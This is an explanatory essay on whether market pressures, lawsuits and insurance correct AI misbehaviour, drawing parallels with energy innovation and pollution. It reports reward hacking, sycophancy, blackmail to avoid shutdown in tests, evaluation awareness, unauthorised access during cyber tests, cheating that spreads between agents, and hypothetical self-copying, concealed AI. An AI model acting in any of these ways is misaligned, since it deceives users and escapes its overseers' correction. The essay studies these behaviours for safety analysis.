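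This hopeful result depends on easy substitution. With α at one-third, a temporary subsidy is enough only if ε is at least 1.5 and the environment is still in good condition. If ε is between 1 and 1.5, cheap clean energy makes the whole economy grow, including dirty production, so the government has to intervene permanently. Below 1, only an end to growth prevents the disaster. Acemoglu and colleagues didn't estimate ε. They used values of 3 and 10 because they expected clean energy to be a close substitute once people could store and transport it.

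They recommend both a carbon tax and research subsidies. In one version of their example, a tax alone has to start 40 times higher, because it must redirect research as well as reduce pollution. The cost of delay is much less certain. Waiting ten years costs the equivalent of 8.5% of consumption in one version and 0.04% in another, depending on the elasticity and how heavily people discount the future.

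### Evidence from car engines and power stations

Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016), in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, tested these ideas on the patents of 3,412 firms between 1986 and 2005. They counted electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles as clean, and internal combustion engines as dirty. They calculated a fuel price for each firm from prices in the countries where it had sought patents before 1986, since fuel prices differ between countries mostly because of taxes. Firms facing 10% higher fuel prices filed about 10% more clean patents and 6% fewer dirty ones.

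The fall in dirty patents is a more reliable result than the rise in clean ones. In tests using fuel taxes alone, all three statistical methods showed the fall, but only one clearly showed the rise. Government research spending on clean transport had no detectable effect, which fits poorly with the advice on subsidies drawn from the 2012 model.

Firms also tended to stay in their old field. A 10% larger stock of past engine patents was associated with 5.6% more new engine patents, but only 1.4% more clean ones. In a simulation, the stock of clean patents overtook the stock of engine patents well after 2030 if fuel prices stayed at their 2005 level, and by 2020 if they rose permanently by 40%. If petrol costs $1.20 a litre, raising its price by 40% would require a carbon charge of about $200 a ton, ten times today's average.

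Higher fossil fuel prices do not always encourage invention in clean electricity. Lazkano and Pham, in *Which Fossil fuel Taxes Promote Innovation in Renewable Electricity Generation?*, studied patents from 1963 to 2011 and found that a 10% higher coal price was associated with 3.6% less invention in renewables. They explain that wind and solar plants depended on coal plants to keep the grid supplied when there was too little wind or sun. Coal and renewables were therefore complements, and expensive coal made both less attractive. Cheap storage would weaken that dependence, so the result may not hold for grids with large batteries.

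### How plentiful fuel made the problem larger

Depletion could have had some of the same effect as a carbon tax. The expensive coal that Jevons feared, for example, would have slowed global warming. When Acemoglu and colleagues add to their model a fuel that costs more to extract as it runs out, research eventually moves to clean technology without any policy, and the economy can escape disaster.

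The supply of fossil fuels grew along with demand. Schwerhoff and Stuermer found that prices stayed mostly flat over a long period, and they conclude that climate models can reasonably assume production will grow without rising prices. At the present rate of use, American coal recoverable with current technology would last 470 years, and recoverable natural gas would last 98. Running out of these fuels would have limited emissions, but explorers and engineers kept that from happening as forecast.

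Natural gas emits much less carbon than coal, and *Climate Change, Directed Innovation, and Energy Transition* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the shale gas boom at first lowered emissions from American electricity by about 4.5%. But the boom also made clean research less profitable, and renewable energy's share of American patents fell from 1.9% in 2009 to 0.8% in 2016. In the paper's model, the boom leaves emissions from electricity 30 to 35% higher in 2100 than they would have been without it.

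In this model, the country never leaves fossil fuels with the support that clean energy received between 2006 and 2020, but it does leave them, after a long delay, if the larger subsidies of the Inflation Reduction Act stay in place permanently. Congress cut back many of those subsidies in 2025.

Cheap gas probably explains only part of the fall in patents, which also happened in France and Germany, where nobody produces shale gas. The forecast for 2100 needs even more caution, because the main model includes improvements in power plants from research but not from what manufacturers learn by building more plants.

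### The reply from solar panels and batteries

Solar power kept getting cheaper while the patents declined. The price of panels has historically fallen by about 20% each time the total number produced doubled:

price after n doublings = starting price × 0.8^n

World solar capacity grew about a thousandfold between 2000 and 2022, which is ten doublings, and the formula gives a price fall of 89%. The actual fall was larger. Lithium-ion battery packs also became about 90% cheaper between 2010 and 2024.

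Governments created much of the demand for solar panels. Japan began to subsidise rooftop panels in 1994, and a German law of 2000 guaranteed producers of solar power a high price for twenty years. Chinese manufacturers, also with state support, built enormous factories to supply these buyers. Private demand drove more of the early development of batteries, because people were willing to pay for phones and laptops long before governments subsidised electric cars.

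Research made solar panels cheaper, as did larger factories. Acemoglu and colleagues cite an estimate that public and private research produced about 60% of the fall in panel costs between 1980 and 2012, for example by letting manufacturers cut silicon into thinner wafers. Some of that progress would have come without climate policy, but companies had much more reason to improve panels once they had customers.

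Solar power is the best evidence that governments can create a corrective feedback where the market has none. Buyers who don't care about the climate now choose solar panels because they are cheap, and their purchases help make the next panels cheaper. Governments had to pay for this process for many years before it could run largely by itself, and in 1994 or 2000 they could not be sure it ever would.

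The feedback still changes the price of the alternative but leaves the damage unpriced. An owner who has already paid for a coal plant may keep running it, and cheaper electricity encourages people to use more. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels reached another record in 2025.

### When the damage cannot be undone

The 2012 model includes a point of no return, using this equation for the quality of the environment, S:

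S next year = (1 + δ) × S this year − damage from pollution

Here δ is the share by which nature repairs itself each year, and S cannot rise above its unpolluted level. Suppose that level is 100, δ is 1%, and pollution reduces S by 0.8 a year. At 100, nature can repair 1 a year, so the pollution does no lasting harm. If S drops below 80, nature repairs less than 0.8, and the same amount of pollution makes S fall a little faster every year. If S reaches zero, it stays there even if all pollution stops.

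The real climate has no single threshold that scientists can locate so precisely. Ice sheets and forests may each have their own, at temperatures known only roughly. But the example shows why a charge that is slightly too low can be much more dangerous than it was for the power station. Each ton from the station did the same $40 of damage, so half the right charge achieved most of the gain, whereas near a threshold the last few tons can do more harm than all the earlier ones. In 1974 Martin Weitzman showed that when damage rises this steeply, a firm limit on quantity is usually safer than a charge. The Montreal Protocol set limits of that kind.

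Thresholds also make it dangerous to wait for evidence of damage. Copper buyers can wait for the price to rise before they respond, because failing to save copper the year before is seldom disastrous. But carbon dioxide accumulates, and part of every ton stays in the air for thousands of years, so a government that acts only once the harm is obvious has already committed later generations to much of it.

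Officials can impose a charge or a limit earlier than that, because they can base it on a forecast. They did this with CFCs, but scientists still don't expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to return to its 1980 condition until about 2066, almost eighty years after the treaty. When countries stopped using leaded petrol, the lead in children's blood fell quickly, but most of the harm to children already exposed was permanent.

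## Market pressures that correct AI misbehaviour today

When customers can see that a chatbot is faulty, the company selling it can lose their business, which gives it a reason to fix the fault. Everyday AI failures of this kind are more like a cobalt shortage, which market pressure can correct, than like air pollution, where the owner of a power station loses nothing when smoke makes people ill downwind.

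### Six conditions for a correction

Resource scarcity tended to bring its own remedy when six conditions held together:

| Condition | Where it held | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| The problem shows early | Coal pits got deeper long before the seams were empty | Leaded petrol poisoned children slowly for half a century |
| The signal is hard to fake | Copper buyers had to pay the market price | Nearly all researchers on leaded petrol depended on the industry |
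| Those who can act bear the cost | Toolmakers paid for their own cobalt | Power stations paid nothing for their smoke |
| Harm grows gradually | Copper ore became poorer over centuries | Northern cod collapsed within a few years |
| Alternatives exist | Ceramic magnets were already on sale | Loggers could not discover more old-growth forest |
| The response outruns the damage | Companies added copper reserves faster than they mined them | Whaling nations stopped when a few hundred Antarctic blue whales were left |

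A correction can fail if one condition is missing, but many ordinary AI failures meet all six. Suppose an assistant writes a program that crashes. The customer finds out within minutes, and advertising can't convince them that the program works. They can switch to a rival assistant, and the developer loses money if they do. One bad program does limited harm, and the developer can usually release a better model within months.

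Now suppose the program passes all the customer's tests, but only because the assistant has written the expected answers into it. Researchers call this reward hacking: earning a good score by exploiting flaws in how people measure the work. The customer sees that the tests passed and may well renew the subscription. The developer can still fix the fault, but can no longer detect it from its sales.

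### What customers can make developers pay for

Alignment research is work on getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend. It has commercial value because people value a system less if they can't trust it. Businesses increasingly use agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, and an agent is most useful with access to code, files and payments. Few businesses will give that access to an agent that deletes data or claims to have done work it hasn't, so a developer that can prevent such behaviour will sell more.

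Suppose the developer of a coding assistant loses $20 million a year in sales because customers catch the assistant cheating on tests. A research project that costs $5 million and halves the cheating would recover $10 million a year and pay for itself in six months. If customers received just as many bad programs but noticed only a tenth as much of the cheating, the developer would lose $2 million a year, and the same project would recover $1 million a year and take five years to pay for itself.

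Developers also keep only part of the benefit of their research, as inventors of energy-saving machines did. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has published some of its alignment training methods in detail, and its competitors can use them without paying. This is good for all developers' customers, but it weakens the commercial incentive to do the research.

Many researchers at the leading AI companies work on alignment because they fear what future systems could do, and would want to do it even if today's products sold well. The existence of alignment research therefore doesn't prove that customers caused it. Economists had the same trouble working out how much progress in mining was a response to scarcity. Customers' influence is easier to see when a company reverses a decision within days of a public complaint.

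### The flattering version of GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and made it sycophantic. It praised almost any idea a user proposed. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

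The fault came from training on what users liked. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, the developer scores them with several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, argued that sycophancy probably results when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer.

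A few of OpenAI's expert testers said before the launch that the model "felt" slightly off. But the model did well on the standard tests, none of the release tests measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. OpenAI trusted the users over the testers and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI began releasing the model on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users and AI experts complained widely that it was endorsing delusions and destructive ideas (VentureBeat, *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong*, 2025). By Sunday OpenAI had decided that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The correction took five days, compared with about two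 years for the rare earth shortage of 2010.

The rollback was quick because OpenAI controlled the product, still had the old version, and the flattery was extreme enough to embarrass the company. A model only slightly more flattering than the old one might have kept its good ratings and stayed in use. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block launches over behaviour problems even when users seemed pleased.

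Sycophancy persisted after the update. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that sycophantic answers had fallen from 14.5% to under 6% on prompts designed to provoke them. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT at the same time. Many users protested, some because they missed GPT-4o's warmth. Within days OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers, and it kept it available in ChatGPT until February 2026.

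OpenAI's customers objected to crude flattery, but some of them paid to keep a model that flattered more than its successor. Myra Cheng and colleagues found the same preference for flattery in experiments published in 2025. People who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic chatbot became surer that they were right and less willing to make peace, yet they rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Part of the harm falls on the other person in the quarrel, who isn't the chatbot's customer. A developer that judges its models by ratings and repeat visits will tend to make them more sycophantic.

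### Whether faults shrink from one model to the next

The most impressive improvement is on a test that Anthropic published in 2025. The test places a model in a fictional company where it can avoid shutdown by blackmailing an engineer. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in up to 96% of trials, and that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so at all.

The detailed account of this work, by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describes experiments with an older model, Claude Sonnet 4. They measured how often it misbehaved in three tests that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime:

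| Extra training | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its values | About 3% |
| A set of those examples nearly three times as large | About 1% |
| A much smaller set of advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | About 1% |

The advice worked as well as the large set of examples with one twenty-eighth as much text, although it was much less like the tests. Its quality mattered a great deal, as the rate was 19% without the last step, in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why).

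Training on situations that resembled the tests improved the test scores but not the results of separate audits, so it made misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer. Anthropic had used some of this training on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 and the models after it. The first zeros in the series are therefore weak evidence of better behaviour, and the later ones are stronger evidence.

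A model can also score well because it recognises the test. The main example in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk by the researcher Neel Nanda, is Sonnet 4.5, which scored 0% on Anthropic's misalignment tests but had become much better at recognising when it was being tested. Anthropic has since looked for this awareness inside its models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) lists the share of audit transcripts in which awareness of the test seemed to affect the model's behaviour: 32% for Claude Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about how the awareness changed the behaviour. The rise makes the newer models' good scores less reassuring, but without that information we can't conclude that they behave worse outside tests.

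Reading a model's written reasoning is another way to catch misbehaviour, but it is becoming less dependable. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Lindsey, who works on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) at Anthropic, also takes a gloomier view of alignment training than Kutasov and colleagues. He writes that it "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a similar result for one method, training a model on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI systems. The two kinds of documents led to much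 the same scores in realistic tests of chatbots and agents. Kutasov and colleagues had found that documents about well-behaved AI systems helped, and that the benefit survived later training.

These findings are compatible because the teams used different models, documents and tests, and Kutasov and colleagues were describing the methods that had worked best. Developers can evidently find training that carries over to new situations, but they can't yet be sure beforehand that a given method will, so fixing one complaint may leave closely related faults in place.

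The most serious incidents of 2026 happened while evaluators were testing how well Claude models could hack into simulated computer networks, with the models' usual cybersecurity safeguards turned off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which a model gained unauthorised access to real systems. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but someone had mistakenly connected the test environment to the internet. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, the evaluators deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access. In nine of 43 runs it went beyond its task in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

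One of the four cases dated from January, but Anthropic did not find it until August. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious, which suggests that such behaviour is very rare in its own records. But a fault that takes seven months to find gives nobody an early signal, and customers played no part in finding this one.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to poor security and partly to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task. The company had already described both faults in earlier system cards, the reports it publishes on the abilities and risks of new models, but had not managed to remove them.

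In November 2025 Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, judged most current language models "pretty well aligned" but worried about later ones (evhub, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*). Ten months later Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing the incidents. It also reported mixed results on the company's standard safety tests compared with Mythos 5. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively agreed that the risk was still low for the next model (Mowshowitz 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*).

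Specific faults that developers can measure have clearly shrunk, and some have nearly vanished. There is much less evidence that misbehaviour in general is shrinking. Newer models also do longer and more consequential work, so even a lower rate of misbehaviour could cause more damage.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Developers mostly test models one at a time, but companies now run agents in teams that read one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested how this affects cheating in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. An agent could pass only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could fail the test or report it.

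Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated, compared with 33% of those in teams in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions saying that code that passes the visible tests is accepted. Once a teammate's cheat appeared in the shared record as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too.

Some models were much more susceptible than others. The share of agents that cheated rose with the number of accepted cheats in the record:

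| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025, more than a year before the other two, so these figures show no steady improvement across OpenAI's model generations. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Competition between developers could spread that behaviour if customers knew about it. But Vaid cites another study, by Hu and colleagues, in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. Either Anthropic has improved its models since then, or the ranking depends on the test.

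Rejecting bad work protected the teams less than one would expect. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. A customer who returns a faulty machine is rid of it, but a rejected cheat stays in the record, where other agents can learn a working method from it.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each. The share of cheats rose from 11% in the next round to 30% three rounds later when honest agents kept silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings about the faulty test.

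This evidence is limited because all the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. Also, when the agents in the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 followed the rule. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents in a different experiment cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. The rate was 39% when a fresh agent took over with only written notes, so companies may be able to limit the problem by restarting their agents.

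*DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind study of how agents collaborate, in which 100 agents worked on mathematical problems under instructions not to cheat. One found a flaw in the automatic grader, and the exploit spread through their shared library in 27 minutes. About a quarter of the agents responded by checking the others' work, refusing to take part or filing complaints. No customer could have reacted that fast, so any defence against this kind of cheating has to be in place before the work starts.

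Developers can respond to misbehaviour faster by using AI to do the research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten known faults, including deception and sycophancy. The agents could test an idea by training a model for about half an hour. Their best methods beat those of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents' methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But the agents needed a benchmark for each fault, so somebody had to notice and measure it first. Such agents would have helped with GPT-4o's flattery in May 2025 but not in March, when OpenAI's release process had no test for it.

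### Lawsuits and insurance

Courts can make an AI developer pay for harm that its customers overlook or even enjoy, and can also make the company that uses an AI system pay. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay about C$800 to a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The sum was trivial for an airline, but the company that had to pay it could also correct or replace the chatbot.

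Character.AI, whose service lets people talk with invented characters, faced far more serious suits. Many of its users were teenagers. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become deeply attached to one of its chatbots. A federal judge let most of the case go ahead in May 2025, and other families also sued. That November the company stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. In January 2026 it agreed to settle the Garcia case and several others. It announced bankruptcy in October 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026).

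The ban on open-ended chats was a real correction, and the lawsuits and pressure from politicians very probably contributed to it. It came 21 months after the boy's death. Customers were unlikely to demand the ban, because emotional attachment was a large part of what they came for.

Bankruptcy also limits how much a lawsuit can deter. Suppose a company has $30 million in assets and sells a product that could cause $300 million of harm. It can lose only $30 million, so its owners have too little reason to prevent the rest of the harm.

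Insurance could turn such risks into a price before anyone is hurt. Suppose an insurer estimates a 2% chance each year that a retailer's AI agent will cause a $5 million claim. It has to charge at least $100,000 a year to cover the expected loss. If a safer model halves the chance, the premium can fall by $50,000, and the retailer would save money by switching if the safer model costs less than $50,000 more a year. An insurer sees claims from many businesses, so its premiums could reflect faults that a single retailer has never come across.

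Insurers need past claims to estimate these chances, and they have few for AI. Developers also replace their models every few months, which makes old claims a poor guide. One faulty model could hurt thousands of policyholders in the same week, whereas fires and burglaries mostly affect them separately. In 2025 several American insurers, including W. R. Berkley, moved to exclude AI-related claims from some business policies. Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. But in 2025 some insurers at Lloyd's of London began to sell cover, designed by the start-up Armilla, for losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected. Armilla assesses a model before it offers cover, so a developer benefits from a good result.

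An insurance exclusion signals that AI is risky, but it doesn't distinguish a careful developer from a careless one. A retailer without cover still bears the cost of its agent's mistakes and would benefit from a safer model, but it has no premium from which to judge how much that model is worth.

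## Whether such pressures would reach catastrophic misalignment

Suppose a misaligned AI system can copy itself onto computers its developer doesn't control and pay to keep the copies running. Its aims would lead it to resist anyone who tried to switch it off, but for now it works well and customers like it.

All six conditions for a correction are in doubt for catastrophic misalignment. The fault may not show until the system has escaped, and the system has a reason to hide it. The developer would bear only a tiny part of the loss. The harm could arrive all at once. Customers could switch to another company's model, but it may have the same fault because developers train their models in similar ways, and switching would not stop copies that have already escaped. People would then have to catch up with a system that works faster than they do.

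### What safety is worth, and to whom

Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion, and there is a 1% chance that its next model will kill everyone. A project that cuts the chance to 0.9% is worth 0.1% of $1 trillion, or $1 billion, to the shareholders. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules. By that measure, the project is worth $10,000 to each of the 330 million people in the United States, or $3.3 trillion in total. If it costs $5 billion, a company that cares only about its own value will turn it down, although Americans would gain 660 times the cost.

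This is an externality like the smoke from the power station, except that the people who run the company would die too. Their interest in their own survival adds fairly little to the project's value. If the company has 5,000 employees and each values their life at $10 million, the project is worth another $50 million to them. Ten founders who valued their lives at $10 billion each would add $100 million. The total is still far below $5 billion.

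In a 2026 paper for the Australian Treasury, the economist and politician Andrew Leigh argues that both markets and governments will probably spend too little on preventing extinction, because much of the benefit goes to other countries and to people not yet born.

Company leaders seem aware of the danger. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, report that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have put the chance of human extinction at roughly 10 to 25% in interviews and have continued building AI. A leader who believes this can still have a reason to continue if a less careful rival would otherwise build it first. An engineer considering resigning can reason the same way, since the company would hire someone nearly as good.

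### A race that nobody wants to end in disaster

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman turned this reasoning into a small model. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team scores 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. Here e measures enmity, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

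Suppose no team knows how skilled anyone is, itself included. If one of n teams lowers its safety by a small amount x, its chance of winning rises by x/μ, and winning is worth s × e more than losing. But there was already a 1/n chance that it would win, and in that case it has added x to the risk of disaster. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

s = μ / (e × n)

If the result is above 1, the teams choose complete safety. The table gives the chance of disaster when μ is 1, so that the largest possible advantage in skill counts for as much as dropping every precaution:

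| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any skill level | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Nobody can measure μ or e for real companies, so these results are not forecasts. They do show that teams will risk a disaster in which they would lose everything, so sharing the danger is not enough to make developers careful. In these cases, more teams and more enmity increase the danger, and so does knowing how skilled rivals are. When everyone's skill is public, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by e, so a leader with a rival close behind takes few precautions.

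The model is too pessimistic in some respects. In the model, safety always slows a team down, but in practice a coding assistant that doesn't cheat is easier to sell. The model also allows only one race, so nobody learns from an accident. If skill matters five times as much, the risk with two bitter enemies drops to between 0 and 19%, depending on what they know.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that competition can also improve safety. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but suspects some recruits name a practice to fit in. He also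 points out that Anthropic has to stay near the front of AI development to have this influence, which gives its rivals another reason to hurry.

Recruits can reward only the practices they can see, and many of them evidently think this pressure is too weak. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of the leading companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow everyone down together.

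### Whether smaller accidents would come first

Customers and testers judge a model by what it does. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that a model is misaligned and behaves well only while people can still correct it. If such a model would never slip, no number of clean tests will change that estimate, because an aligned model would pass them too. If it would slip in 1% of tests, 300 clean results bring the chance down to about 0.5%. The value of testing therefore depends on how often misaligned models slip, and newer models are getting better at recognising tests.

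Optimists reply that models will misbehave clumsily before they can do so skillfully, so small disasters will come before a large one. There is now good evidence for this. In 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) reports that the agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to break into the grader that scored their work. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal.

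The companies did respond. OpenAI paused training for two weeks (Kahn, 2026). After its own incidents, Anthropic paused some training and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, who had to meet set security criteria before returning to product work (Axios, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reports that the wave of incidents prompted the employees' statement, and that some in the industry saw the pauses as a result of it.

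So warning accidents can produce a correction, and this one was fast compared with the response to leaded petrol. But it was small relative to the danger Amodei thinks the incident revealed. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

A warning also helps only if people fix the cause. Developers can train away the behaviour that alarmed them without changing much else, as Anthropic did with some earlier models. The next such accident may then happen only once the model is more capable.

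In the worst case, human extinction, nobody would be left to learn from the failure. Growiec and Prettner treat an AI takeover as irreversible because machines' abilities grow so much faster than people's. Even investors have little reason to look for this danger, since they could not profit from correctly predicting extinction.

### Gradual deployment and faster safety research

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the best-known argument for a slower and safer path. They distinguish between inventing a capability and putting it to use. Hospitals, banks and power companies take years or decades to reorganise around a new technology, and regulators slow them further where lives are at stake. An AI will have to prove reliable on less important decisions long before anyone trusts it with important ones. They also point out that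 careful self-driving car companies did better than reckless ones.

This is a strong argument against a sudden takeover through the ordinary economy. It is weaker for the AI companies, which can use a new model in their own research as soon as they have trained it, without waiting for cautious customers. Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, says that AI already writes most of the code at the major companies. A record of good behaviour on small tasks could also mislead, because a misaligned system waiting for larger tasks would build up the same record.

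AI could speed up alignment research as well as the development of dangerous capability. AI agents have already outperformed experienced researchers at reducing known faults in models. But speeding up both equally doesn't change which comes first. Suppose alignment needs four more years of research at today's pace, and dangerous capability needs three. If AI doubles the speed of both, alignment will take two years and dangerous capability will take one and a half. In this example, alignment would come first only if its research sped up by more than a third relative to capability research, or if somebody deliberately held capability back.

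Governments are even slower. Amodei observes that AI can go from "an amusing toy" to something like a country of geniuses in the several years Congress can take to pass a law.

### Would a misaligned system trade with people?

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, defends the market in a case where most people expect it to fail. He supposes that a superintelligent AI wants to make paperclips, cares nothing for people, and needs the zinc they own. It can buy the zinc or steal it. If people can punish theft, and would lose less by punishing it than by tolerating it, the AI will buy the zinc.

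He then considers cases where people have fewer defences. If the AI is too strong to punish but has rivals, people can move to whichever AI takes least. If there is only one AI, a patient one will still take only part of what people produce, as a sensible tyrant taxes farmers without starving them. If that AI doesn't care about long-term output, people can refuse to produce more than they need to live on until it pays in advance. The worst outcome requires an impatient AI that people can neither punish nor escape.

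Thompson is right that strength and bad aims do not by themselves prove that disaster will follow. But after the first case, his argument depends on people having something to offer. If machines could mine zinc more cheaply than people can, a strike by human miners would be no threat, and the land that feeds them might be worth more with a factory on it. Even a patient AI might not spare them, because if it had better investments, it could have the same reason to use people up as an owner of slow-breeding whales has to hunt them all. Thompson also grants that advanced systems have strong incentives to hide their aims during training, so people may discover those aims only after deployment.

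### Models in which one person chooses for everyone

Economists have also worked out how much a society should spend on safety. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue that faster technical progress could make an existential catastrophe less likely, partly because society may spend less time at a dangerous stage. If a technology carries a risk of 0.1% a year, the total risk is about 10% over a century, but only about 5% if a safer technology replaces it after fifty years.

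Richer people will also pay more to stay alive. Suppose a year of life is worth five years' consumption to people today. With a standard utility function, if their consumption doubles, a year of life will be worth eleven years of the new consumption. They will then pay 4.4 times as much for the same increase in safety. Risk may therefore rise with technology at first and fall later. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this pattern an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar idea about inequality and income.

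They recognise that faster progress can raise the total risk if policy is bad enough or if speed itself adds to the danger. Both exceptions could apply to misaligned AI, because hurrying from one system to the next leaves less time to check each one. David Thorstad objects that technology drives the risk, not consumption, so growing richer need not reduce it (Harris 2023, *Summary*).

The most important condition here is who decides. The later version by Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) refers to "a planner's willingness to pay for safety". A planner is an imaginary ruler who weighs everyone's interests and can carry out the best policy. Carl Shulman, who helped create the race model, objected that an earlier version treats safety policy as one collective decision for the whole world, according to a commenter who quotes him in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*.

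Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, also lets a single representative person choose. That person should spend a share of income, s, that satisfies

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

where δ is the risk of extinction, η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and V is the value of remaining life in years of consumption. Jones suggests cautious values of 1% for δ, 0.01 for η and 180 for V, which gives 1.8% of national income. In the full model, the best share is 15.8% a year for a decade, or 8.3% if the risk is only 0.5%. Jones finds cases in which spending nothing is best, mostly where the risk is low and money does little to reduce it.

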